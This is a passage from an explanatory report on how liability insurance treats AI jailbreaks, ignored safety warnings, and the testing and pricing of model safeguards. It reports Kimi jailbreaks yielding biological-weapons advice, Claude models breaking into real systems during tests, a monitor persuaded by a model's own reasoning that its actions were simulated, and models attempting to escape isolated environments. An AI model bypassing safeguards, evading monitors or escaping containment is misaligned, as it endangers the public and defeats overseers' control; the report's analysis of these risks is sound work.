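| ISO standard pollution exclusion | "discharge, dispersal, seepage, migration, release or escape" of pollutants | Probably doesn't apply, because it mainly concerns the policyholder's own sites, waste and operations. A broader version, the total pollution exclusion, might. |
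| ISO standard war exclusion | "warlike action by a military force" | Doesn't apply to an ordinary criminal, but might apply to an attack by a government's forces. |
| NMA2918 | "committed for political, religious, ideological or similar purposes" | Depends on the attacker's motive, so it could exclude an attack with any weapon, but not one over a private grudge. |

The developer probably won't gain much by arguing that it supplied only information and never handled a dangerous substance, because most of these clauses depend on how the injury happened rather than what the policyholder sells. American courts also tend to read "arising out of" broadly, so a fairly loose causal connection is enough.

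A more promising argument is that its own negligence was a separate cause. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol to make it fire very easily. While he was driving off-road on a hunt, he hit a bump, and the gun went off and injured his passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries involving the use of a car, but the Supreme Court of California held that the policy still covered the injury because filing the trigger was an independent cause.

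The developer could compare its careless safeguards to the filed trigger. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gun could have injured someone without the car, whereas the developer's carelessness hurt nobody until the attacker used the weapon. NMA2918 is also meant to rule out such arguments, since it applies "regardless of any other cause or event" that contributed to the loss.

The developer could also dispute whether there was a weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's car and door handle. The US Supreme Court held that a federal law on chemical weapons didn't cover such a local crime. The ruling concerned a criminal statute, but the developer could use it to argue that a single poisoning doesn't involve a "chemical weapon" under CL370, which doesn't define the term. That argument would be much harder to make about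 an attack on a crowd.

### State-backed terrorism insurance

The United States and Britain both support terrorism insurance, but neither scheme is meant to compensate victims directly or to protect a company from lawsuits.

Insurers began to withdraw terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Its 2019 extension runs until the end of 2027. The Act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover in many types of policy, including general liability, and the government shares the cost of a very large attack.

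The Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack as terrorism, which requires an attempt to coerce the American public or influence the government. The Secretary can't certify an attack that causes $5 million or less in insured losses, so Case C, with one victim, would probably not qualify. The government pays nothing until losses across the industry exceed $200 million. An insurer must then absorb losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest, up to an overall annual cap of $100 billion.

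For example, an insurer with $500 million in relevant premiums might pay $300 million in claims after an attack. It would bear the first $100 million and 20 per cent of the remaining $200 million, for a total of $140 million. The government would pay the other $160 million.

The Act doesn't exclude biological attacks, but it doesn't require insurers to cover them. The terrorism cover an insurer offers can have the same exclusions as the rest of the policy. If the developer's general liability policy excludes all injuries from biological agents, adding terrorism cover won't insure them. ISO also has an endorsement that excludes certified attacks using "pathogenic or poisonous biological or chemical materials". The programme excludes professional liability insurance, which probably includes many technology E&O policies, and it doesn't reimburse punitive damages.

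Britain's terrorism insurance scheme, Pool Re, doesn't cover injuries or the developer's liability for them. It began in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. It is a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, and the government guarantees that it can pay. It has covered biological and chemical attacks since 2003, but only for damage to commercial property and business interruption. An attacker acting alone might also fall outside the scheme, because the 1993 law requires an act of terrorism to be connected to an organisation that uses force or violence to influence a government.

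Pool Re could even expose the developer to a larger claim. If an attack contaminates an office building, the owner's insurer can pay for the cleanup and recover much of the cost from Pool Re. The insurer may then have a subrogation claim against the developer.

Local authorities might also sue to recover what they spent on the emergency. General liability policies cover damages "because of" bodily injury, and Barnes & Thornburg says most courts read this to include the cost of treating injuries. But in 2022 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that a pharmacy chain's policy didn't cover counties' claims for the cost of responding to the opioid crisis, because the counties weren't seeking damages for particular people's injuries.

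The victim in Case C may be better off applying to a public fund for victims of crime. Great Britain's scheme pays up to £500,000 and doesn't require victims to sue anyone. American states run similar funds, usually with much lower limits.

### Evidence of attempted biological misuse

No published account of the Kimi jailbreak mentions an injury. The best recent evidence on how people might misuse AI for biology comes from another developer, Anthropic. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, its September 2026 report on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes five cases in which people used Claude models for research that could support biological weapons.

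The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't say that any of them intended harm. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some could have been useful for either medicine or weapons, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't tell which purpose the researchers intended. Anthropic says the cases don't show that a biological attack using Claude is imminent.

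*Biological weapons researchers were using AI. Insurers should know* (Rosanes, 2026), published in Insurance Business, says the report has implications for several types of insurance. For injury claims, the report is more useful as evidence of what developers can foresee than as a guide to how often attacks will happen. An insurer can't calculate a loss rate from five cases with no known victims, but a claimant or the developer's own insurer could cite them to show that the developer foresaw the misuse.

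The report could also make causation harder to prove, which the trial by Hong and colleagues already suggests would be difficult. In one case, a platform that gave researchers access to Claude used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. If an attacker could have done the same, a developer might argue that better safeguards on its own model would have made no difference.

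Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly passing some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. It counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has an interest in making the accusation. If the developer in Case C did this, the victim might sue it over advice from another company's model. The two companies' insurers would then first have to establish whose safeguards had failed.

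## What an unanswered warning does to cover

Mindgard published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after its first email to Moonshot. A delay like that can help a claimant prove negligence. It can also cause a developer to lose its coverage, even under a policy that plainly covers jailbreaks, because liability insurers consider what a policyholder knew before it bought the policy and when it told them.

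Nothing public shows what insurance Moonshot has, so the examples below use an invented developer.

### Notice and prior knowledge

A developer with a claims-made policy can use a notice of circumstances to place a later lawsuit under its current policy, but it has to send the notice before that policy expires.

Some American policies also set a deadline for reporting the lawsuit itself. A cyber endorsement from CNA (2024) covers only claims made against the policyholder and reported to the insurer during the policy period or an agreed extension. American courts tend to enforce these deadlines strictly. Under general liability policies, however, most states let an insurer refuse a claim for late notice only if the delay harmed the insurer.

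If the developer sends no notice, the next year's policy may not cover the lawsuit either, because of a prior-knowledge exclusion. Such an exclusion removes cover for claims arising from facts that the policyholder knew before a stated date and could reasonably have expected to lead to a claim. In *Selko v. Home Insurance* (1998), a federal appeals court applied one by asking first what the policyholder actually knew, and then whether a reasonable professional who knew those facts would have expected a claim. A developer that read the email and sincerely thought it harmless could therefore still lose its cover.

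The exclusion's reach depends heavily on the stated date. If it is the first day of the current policy, the exclusion applies to a warning from the previous month. Some insurers instead use a "continuity date", the day the policyholder first bought this cover from them. If a developer has stayed with one insurer since 2023, the exclusion might then not apply to an email it received in 2026.

### What a buyer has to disclose

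A buyer can also lose cover because of what it left out when it applied. In Britain, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give the insurer a "fair presentation" of the risk. The business must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to offer cover and on what terms.

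A company can't escape this duty by leaving the email unread. Under the Act, a company is taken to know what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, plus what a reasonable search would have revealed. For an AI developer, a reasonable search would surely include asking the security team about outside reports.

In most American states, the buyer's main duty is to answer the insurer's questions truthfully, though California also requires buyers to volunteer facts they know to be material. The difference is often small in practice, because E&O applications usually ask whether the buyer knows of anything that could lead to a claim. If a buyer answers "no" and the insurer can show that the answer was false and material, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, cancelling it as if it had never existed.

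A developer may have to disclose a warning to its insurer even if the warning arrives after it completes the application form. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), filed in an American case, quotes an application that required the buyer to report material changes between signing the form and the start of the policy. Under that wording, a developer that signed on 10 July for a policy starting on 1 September would have to send a correction after a warning email on 27 July.

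### A renewal on 1 September

Suppose the invented developer has a technology E&O policy that expires on 31 August 2026. On 27 July a security firm emails it about a jailbreak, and nobody replies. The developer renews on 1 September for a premium of $120,000 without mentioning the email. In November a deployer sues over the same jailbreak. Damages and legal costs total $2.1 million. All of this is the kind of loss the policy covers, and the developer must pay the first $100,000.

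If the developer gave its insurer proper notice in August, the old policy covers the November lawsuit and pays $2 million. If the developer renewed with the same insurer, saying nothing more at renewal would probably do no harm, since the insurer already has the information. If it moved to a new insurer, it would still have to tell that insurer about the email. The new insurer might exclude the jailbreak, but the old policy would cover this lawsuit.

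Giving notice in August also keeps the claim under the old policy's wording, so any AI exclusion the insurer adds on 1 September won't apply to it.

If the developer didn't give notice, the old policy pays nothing, because nobody made a claim before it expired. Coverage then depends on the new policy and the law that governs it.

| What happened | What the insurer pays | Effect on the rest of the new policy |
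|---|---|---|
| The developer gave notice in August | $2,000,000, under the old policy | None |
| No notice, and a prior-knowledge exclusion applies | $0 | Other claims keep their cover |
| No notice; under British law, the insurer would have charged $200,000 if it had known | $1,200,000 | The insurer can reduce other claims in the same way |
| No notice; under British law, the insurer would have excluded this jailbreak | $0 | Other claims keep their cover |
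| No notice; under American law, the insurer rescinds because of a false answer | $0, but it returns the $120,000 premium | The developer loses cover for the whole year |

The $1.2 million comes from a formula in the British Act. The developer paid 60 per cent of the premium it should have paid ($120,000 out of $200,000), so the insurer pays 60 per cent of the $2 million. If the omission was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can instead refuse every claim and keep the premium.

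Before November, this developer is in much the same position as the one in Case D. A notice of circumstances won't make the insurer pay for repairing the safeguards or answering a regulator, but it is cheap to send and protects the developer if somebody sues later. The main drawback is that the insurer may charge more at renewal, which is probably why some companies put off sending one.

### Whether an email is a circumstance

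All of this assumes that the developer had to report the email to its insurer. The developer could reasonably argue that it didn't, because the email came from a company that sells AI security testing and described no victim, complaint or demand for money. The Next Web reported that no model in Cisco's tests was fully resistant, so any developer could expect to receive similar reports regularly. If each one counted as a reportable circumstance, developers would be writing to their insurers every week.

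English case law gives this argument some support when the policy requires notice of events "likely" to lead to a claim. In *Zurich Insurance v Maccaferri* (2016), a worker seriously injured his eye using a tool that Maccaferri had supplied. The Court of Appeal read "likely" to mean at least an even chance, judged at the time of the event, so Maccaferri didn't have to notify Zurich just because a claim was possible. An email about a hypothetical injury probably doesn't meet that test, since even a real injury doesn't necessarily meet it.

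Many professional liability policies instead refer to circumstances that "may" lead to a claim. English judges treat this as a much lower bar, requiring only a real possibility, and the insurer could point to several facts to show it was met. A report like Mindgard's names particular models and a very dangerous subject, and Mindgard repeated its warning a week later. Its founder says the researchers got past the safeguards of both models, so the risk was more than theoretical.

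Publication was also foreseeable. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, dated 14 July, argued for full disclosure of an unfixed flaw in the coding tool Cursor. Anyone who looked up the sender of the 27 July email could have guessed that leaving it unanswered would lead to a public post, and that customers might then complain.

The insurer has the better argument under a "may" clause, and the developer probably has the better one under a "likely" clause. The warning that K2.6 might run code on the developer's machines is more likely to meet either clause than the one about biological advice, because it suggests a specific way a third party could suffer a loss.

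A developer that changes insurers could find that neither policy covers a claim. The old insurer might reject an August notice as too speculative, while the new one might decide that the same email was serious enough to exclude the claim. Buyers can reduce this risk by asking for the same test in both clauses, so that the new policy excludes a known circumstance only if the old policy would have accepted notice of it.

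A vague notice may not help much. In *HLB Kidsons v Lloyd's Underwriters* (2008), an accountancy firm had told its insurers about concerns over its tax schemes, and the Court of Appeal held that the early notice covered only some of the problems that later led to claims. Many American policies require the notice to say what went wrong, when, and who might sue. A developer in Moonshot's position should therefore report both findings. A notice that mentions only biological advice might not cover a later claim like the manufacturer's in Case B.

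### Promises to keep security in place

Insurers also ask buyers what precautions they take, and sometimes make those precautions a condition of cover. Two well-known cyber insurance disputes were about this, but neither ended in a ruling on the main issue.

The first involved International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. Its insurer, Travelers, had asked whether ICS required multi-factor authentication "for administrative or privileged access", according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. (Multi-factor authentication asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.) ICS answered yes. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers found that ICS had used it only to protect its firewall, not its server, according to Browne Jacobson.

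The policy was then less than two months old. Travelers asked a federal court to rescind it in July, and by late August ICS had agreed. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the agreement declared the policy "null and void, from its inception", which left ICS without cover for any claim, past or future. Because the two sides settled, no judge decided whether the answer was a misrepresentation. Taft, a law firm, thought Travelers might have struggled to prove its case, and National Law Review describes the case as limited to its facts.

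An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake. It might tick "yes" to a question on an insurance application about whether it investigates outside reports of safety weaknesses, even though it hadn't answered Mindgard's email. The insurer would then only have to show that the answer was false and that a true one would have changed its decision, not that the email was likely to lead to a claim.

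In the other dispute, the insurer relied on both the policyholder's application and what it did after buying the policy. Cottage Health, a hospital group in California, had left the records of about 32,500 patients publicly accessible on the internet. Columbia Casualty, part of CNA, paid more than $5.1 million for a settlement, lawyers and the response to the breach, then sued to recover the money. Cottage had said that it installed security patches within 30 days and replaced factory default settings. Columbia alleged that some of Cottage's software was too old for patches to exist, and that a default setting had let anonymous users in.

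Columbia's policy excluded any loss involving a failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" in the application. Under a similar clause, a developer that truthfully states in its application that it answers every outside report could lose its cover if it stops doing so six months later.

The same clause made an exception for cases where an individual carelessly circumvented a control. If the developer had a sensible procedure for handling reports and one employee failed to follow it, the developer could try to use that exception. That would be much harder if the developer had no procedure at all, which is how Columbia Casualty described Cottage's security.

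These were the insurer's allegations, and the courts dealt mostly with procedure. Business Insurance (2015) noted that the dismissal of Columbia's original lawsuit didn't address the exclusion. *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told* (Sistrunk, 2017) reports that Columbia sued again after mediation failed, and that the federal court paused that case because of a parallel one in state court.

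British law gives policyholders more protection here. Under the 2015 Act, an insurer can't rely on a broken security condition if the policyholder shows that breaking it couldn't have increased the risk of the loss that actually happened. A developer could use this rule if the attacker used a different jailbreak from the reported one, although the insurer might reply that a proper investigation would have uncovered both.

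### Unpatched software as a comparison

Insurers have some experience with policyholders who know about a flaw and don't fix it. Chubb's neglected software endorsement gives policyholders 45 days to patch a publicly listed vulnerability (Chubb, 2021). After that, the policy still pays, but the policyholder bears a share of the loss that grows in steps (Chubb, 2022).

Other insurers have been harsher. Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) describes policies that deny a claim if the policyholder leaves a vulnerability with a severity score of 8 unpatched for 30 days. Tiago Henriques, the chief underwriting officer at Coalition, objected that hackers only ever exploit about 1 to 2 per cent of new vulnerabilities. Coalition competes with the insurers that use these exclusions, but the objection is fair, because a company that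 patches the dangerous flaws first and leaves an obscure one for later may be managing its security well.

Chubb's 45-day grace period would never have started, because it applies to flaws with an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, where each has a standard identifier called a CVE number. According to HeroDevs' *Cyber insurance and end of life software*, a fix must also be available. A private email about a jailbreak meets neither condition. The K2.6 finding might qualify for a CVE number if the weakness lay in the ordinary software around the model, but the CVE system is poorly suited to a model that will discuss weapons. Even if the grace period had started on 27 July, it would have run out on 10 September, two days before Mindgard published.

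The bigger problem is that jailbreaking has no complete fix. A software company can usually release a patch that closes a hole, and an investigator can check whether a customer installed it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse the reported prompts, but an attacker may succeed with different wording, so nobody can confirm that jailbreaking has been patched by any given date. An insurer that copied the 30-day exclusion into an AI policy might exclude nearly every developer.

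ICS's case is an imperfect guide for a similar reason. Whether a server requires a second proof of identity is a yes-or-no question, but whether a model's safeguards are effective is not. It is much easier to establish whether the developer acknowledged a report, tried to reproduce the problem and recorded a decision, and an insurer could fairly hold the developer to that.

### Deployers and public warnings

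A deployer that uses Kimi had no way of knowing about Mindgard's private email, so it couldn't have disclosed the findings if it renewed its insurance on 1 September. By 1 October the findings were public, and a deployer renewing then could have read about them in the press.

An earlier public warning about K3 concerned cybersecurity rather than bioweapons. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that the UK AISI and CAISI assessment, released on 23 July, found that the model's safeguards had failed to stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations. This would matter most to a deployer that gives K3 access to tools or networks.

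News about a model's weakness is not enough to create a circumstance that a deployer must report. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, and most will never face a claim over it. A reportable circumstance probably requires evidence that connects the weakness to the deployer's own product, such as a successful test of the jailbreak or a customer complaint. In Case A, that evidence appears when the pupil posts the harmful output. The deployer should notify its insurer then, without waiting for the schools to ask for refunds.

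Under the British Act, a buyer renewing its cover needn't tell the insurer what the insurer already knows or should know from doing its business. An insurer that sells technology cover could hardly claim it hadn't heard of a jailbreak that Insurance Business had reported. But it wouldn't know that this particular deployer uses Kimi, so the deployer would have to disclose that.

Many deployers may not know which AI models they are using, and so can't disclose them to an insurer. In *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, Sellers describes a gap between the AI tools that companies quietly adopt and what their brokers write in renewal submissions. A British insurer could argue that a reasonable search would have included asking the supplier. Deployers have good reason to ask, because Chubb warns that claimants may hold a business responsible for harmful output even where the AI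 vendor contributed to the failure.

### Disclosure norms and legal deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles reports of security flaws, normally publishes them after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero usually allows 90 days for a fix. Mindgard published after 47 days, which is fairly ordinary by these standards, particularly as it says it had received no reply.

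Moonshot's silence is harder to defend by these standards. The US government's cybersecurity agency recommends that federal agencies acknowledge a report within three business days, assess it within seven days and resolve it within 90. Those targets don't bind a company in Beijing, but they set separate deadlines for replying and for fixing the problem. A developer can answer an email within a week even if it needs months to strengthen a model's safeguards.

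Two American state laws set much shorter deadlines for serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. A 72-hour deadline starting on 27 July would have ended on 30 July, and a 15-day deadline on 11 August.

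Neither deadline would have applied to Mindgard's report, however. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

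In the Kimi jailbreak, the researchers manipulated the model, and it didn't deceive Moonshot. No one has reported any injury or stolen weights. The law also applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it isn't clear that either Kimi model exceeds that threshold.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which included critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. A jailbreak that produced sound advice on biological weapons might well have qualified. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so the same report probably wouldn't count in New York either, even after January.

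A developer might not have to report even a real injury to the state. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack in Case C has one victim, so unless a court described the jailbreak as a loss of control over the model, the developer could face a multimillion-dollar lawsuit over an event it never had to report. A developer that waits for a legal duty to report before contacting its insurer will therefore often contact it too late.

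The Californian law could still affect cover indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promised in its framework to answer outside reports within ten days, ignoring one could break the law even though the jailbreak wasn't an incident. If the developer had also sent the framework to its insurer with its application, a clause like Columbia's could make keeping that promise a condition of cover.

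## How insurers can test and price safety controls

A factory with sprinklers pays less for fire insurance because insurers have more than a century of claims showing that sprinklers reduce losses. Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and what to charge, have no such record for AI safeguards. They can use test results instead, but many tests measure the wrong thing.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

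Vallance quotes Moonshot's claim of a "high refusal rate" but gives no figure, which an underwriter would want. But even an excellent figure wouldn't have predicted that Mindgard could jailbreak two models, including Kimi K2.6. The cloud company Ubicloud compared several models on published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. K2.6 scored 98.12 for refusing harmful requests and 100 for resisting jailbreaks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98.54 and 100. An insurer relying on those scores would have charged about the same for both models.

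*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that Moonshot's newer model gave harmful help on 0.3 per cent of direct requests but on up to 99.4 per cent when jailbroken.

A high average refusal rate can hide a gap that large. Suppose a model with those two rates receives a million harmful requests, and 1 per cent of them use an attack that works. The 990,000 direct requests produce 2,970 harmful answers, and the 10,000 attacks produce 9,940. The developer could truthfully report that its model refused 98.7 per cent of harmful requests, even though more than three quarters of the harmful answers went to the attackers.

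Even if a model resists all 100 attacks in a test, an insurer can conclude only that its failure rate against attacks of that kind is probably below about 3 per cent. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A more useful number for an insurer is the cost of breaking the safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, ran the same tests on four models in July, not including Kimi. It estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

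Once somebody has found and shared a jailbreak, though, others can use it for free. And $14,000 isn't much to an organised criminal group. FAR.AI warns that a good result is "not a certificate of safety", and it assumed an attacker who makes little effort. So an underwriter could reasonably use the results to rank models, but not to estimate how often any of them will cause a claim.

### What the government tests of Kimi measured

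In July, the British and American institutes examined both how much damage Kimi K3 could do and whether its safeguards would stop it. The safeguards clearly did poorly, since K3 attempted the offensive cyber work the institutes gave it.

The findings on K3's ability were less alarming. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI report that in a separate test involving 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

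A model's ability mostly affects how large a loss could be, and its safeguards affect how often one happens. The July assessment therefore suggests that K3 would be fairly easy to misuse but would do less damage than the best models. Insurers can't use it to judge whether K3's safeguards are worse than those of its American competitors, because the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The assessment also covered only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help underwriters judge the risk from biological advice.

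Results like these go out of date quickly. In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks. Moonshot's statement could still be true, since the model might have been more capable without the change. But a deployer that replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro halfway through a policy year would have taken on a much larger risk than its insurer had priced, perhaps without thinking to tell the insurer.

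### Controls that exist and controls that operate

Accountants use SOC 2, an American reporting system, to report on companies' computer controls. A Type 1 report covers whether a company had suitable controls in place on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. A yes-or-no question on an insurance application usually gives the insurer weaker evidence than a Type 1 report.

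Anthropic (2026) published an unusually detailed example in September, an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were intentionally running without their cyber safeguards. The safeguards flag so much of this kind of work that they would have ended the tests almost at once.

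Anthropic then replayed three of the incidents to see what its classifiers and other safeguards would have done. Auto mode, a feature of its coding product, checks each action before the model takes it.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the attack | Would have blocked the attack | Would have blocked the attack |
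| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reviews activity without blocking it | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model noted the harm in its reasoning |

An applicant with these tools could truthfully tell an insurer that it had classifiers capable of stopping all three attacks, but they wouldn't prevent losses in the one place where it had turned them off. In *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, Hinton (2026) tells underwriters that a company can answer "yes" to every question about its controls even if they weren't working when it needed them.

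The 1 per cent figure is probably the most worrying for an insurer. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it was using was a simulation, and the monitor, which is also an AI model, treated this as a reason to allow the attack. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half the actions. Hinton describes the monitor as running during the incident, but in Anthropic's account it was run later, as a test. An underwriter should therefore ask whether a monitor relies on the model's own explanation of its actions.

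Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages aren't claim rates, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions occur in ordinary use.

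Even the ranking of models depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than Mythos 5.1 in that simulation, taking severely harmful actions in 12 per cent of runs. In another set of tasks, which a model could finish only by trying to get out of its isolated environment, Sonnet 5 tried to escape in 26 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. An insurer that saw only one of the two tests could easily give the discount to the wrong model.

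Anthropic had trouble counting its incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth among transcripts the search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million. A developer asked for its incident count in early August could have wrongly answered "three" in good faith.

### Gallagher Re's criticism of benchmarks

In June the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which helps insurers buy their own insurance, argued that the usual ways of scoring AI models don't suit underwriting. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) quotes the broker as saying that benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss" and lists five gaps.

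The most basic problem with current tests is that benchmarks measure how well a model performs, and a model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions in ways that get its user sued. Developers also increasingly train models on the test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Narrow testing pushes different models towards similar behaviour, and no current method measures whether failures would hit many policyholders at once. People can also type practically anything into a deployed model, so no fixed set of safeguards can anticipate every input.

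The leading models also score close to the maximum on well-known tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95 per cent on one of scientific knowledge, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98 per cent on one of programming. Insurers can't use a score that nearly every applicant achieves to decide which applicants should pay higher premiums.

Pocock (2026), Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, was writing mainly about models that developers release only to selected partners, using Anthropic's Mythos as the example. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. By that standard, Kimi is a fairly good candidate for insurance, since anyone with enough computing power can download and test it. An insurer can therefore find out what it is covering, although being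 easy to test doesn't make Kimi safe.

The insurer would still have to test the version that the policyholder uses. Anzen Research (2026) audited Kimi K3 in two configurations, one with less filtering in front of the model, and found different failures in each. A good refusal score may therefore be due to the hosting company's filter and not to Kimi. A deployer that moved to a cheaper host could lose that protection even though its insurance application still named the same model.

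### From test results to a premium

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim in a year (the frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (the severity). It then adds a margin in case its estimate is wrong or claims are unusually high that year, plus enough to cover its expenses, the broker's commission and a profit.

Suppose a deployer has an estimated 0.1 per cent chance each year of a $1 million loss. If the insurer trusts that estimate, the expected annual loss is $1,000. If it has seen no convincing tests and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true frequency is 0.5 per cent, its average estimate rises to 0.2 per cent and the expected loss to $2,000. The table assumes that expenses, commission and profit take 35 per cent of the premium, and the margins are invented.

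| | Insurer trusts the estimate | Insurer doubts the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.1% | 0.2% on average |
| Severity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty | $300 | $1,250 |
| Expenses, commission and profit | $700 | $1,750 |
| **Premium** | **$2,000** | **$5,000** |

The deployer's safeguards could be identical in both columns. The deployer would then pay $3,000 more because the insurer doesn't know how good those safeguards are, which is the outcome Pocock warned about.

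Better tests could reduce that extra charge, but they cost money. Gallagher Re notes that running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, which is as much as the deployer's whole premium. An insurer with 10,000 policyholders using the same model could spread that cost across them at about 50 cents each, but it couldn't spread the cost of checking each policyholder's own filters and settings this way.

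Frequency is also much harder to estimate than it looks in the table. For jailbreaks, it is the product of at least four numbers. Suppose people try to jailbreak the deployer's product 1,000 times a year and 10 per cent of attempts succeed. One in 1,000 successes causes a loss, and one in 100 of those losses leads to a claim. Multiplying these gives 0.001 claims a year, or about a 0.1 per cent chance of a claim in any year.

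Jailbreak tests help with only one of the four, the share of attempts that succeed. A hosting company can estimate the number of attempts from its logs, but nobody can count attempts on private copies. Very little evidence exists on how often a successful jailbreak leads to harm. Vallance points out that Mindgard hasn't shown that the advice it got from Kimi would work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear effect from the older models it studied. No public record exists of the share of losses that become claims. If the underwriter's guess about harm is ten times too low, the expected loss is $10,000 instead of $1,000, and jailbreak testing would not reveal the mistake.

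Severity is easier to estimate, at least for the insurer, because the policy limit caps what it can pay on each policy. Lawsuits over older kinds of technology failure also give some idea of what a claim might cost.

At an industry panel covered by The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper, a Gallagher Re executive named Scarratt asked whether insurers should price AI liability from lawsuits and past losses or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Lawsuits seem to be the better guide to how severe losses will be, and stress tests to how often they will happen. A lawsuit can take years, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by the time it ends. Hinton quotes Erin Kenneally, a lawyer who founded the firm Elchemy, expressing a similar doubt about relying on the past: "rarely does an AI malfunction necessarily follow a historical pattern".

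### When one flaw affects every policy

Suppose the insurer sells 10,000 policies like the deployer's, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. The expected loss is $10 million a year, the same as in the earlier example of 1,000 policies, whether the losses are independent or share one cause. But a shared flaw could now cost $10 billion, ten times as much as in that example.

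At $2,000 a policy, the insurer collects $20 million a year in premiums. If the losses are independent, their total will exceed that amount only about once in 600 years. If a single flaw hits either every policyholder or none, the insurer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of paying $10 billion, which equals 500 years of premiums.

A common way of measuring risk would miss this. European rules generally require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss. Applied to these policies alone, that test gives a loss of about $19 million if the claims are independent, but zero if they share one cause, because the disaster is rarer than once in 200 years. The test would make the far more dangerous set of policies look safer, so insurers have good reason to work through specific disasters as well as relying on probabilities.

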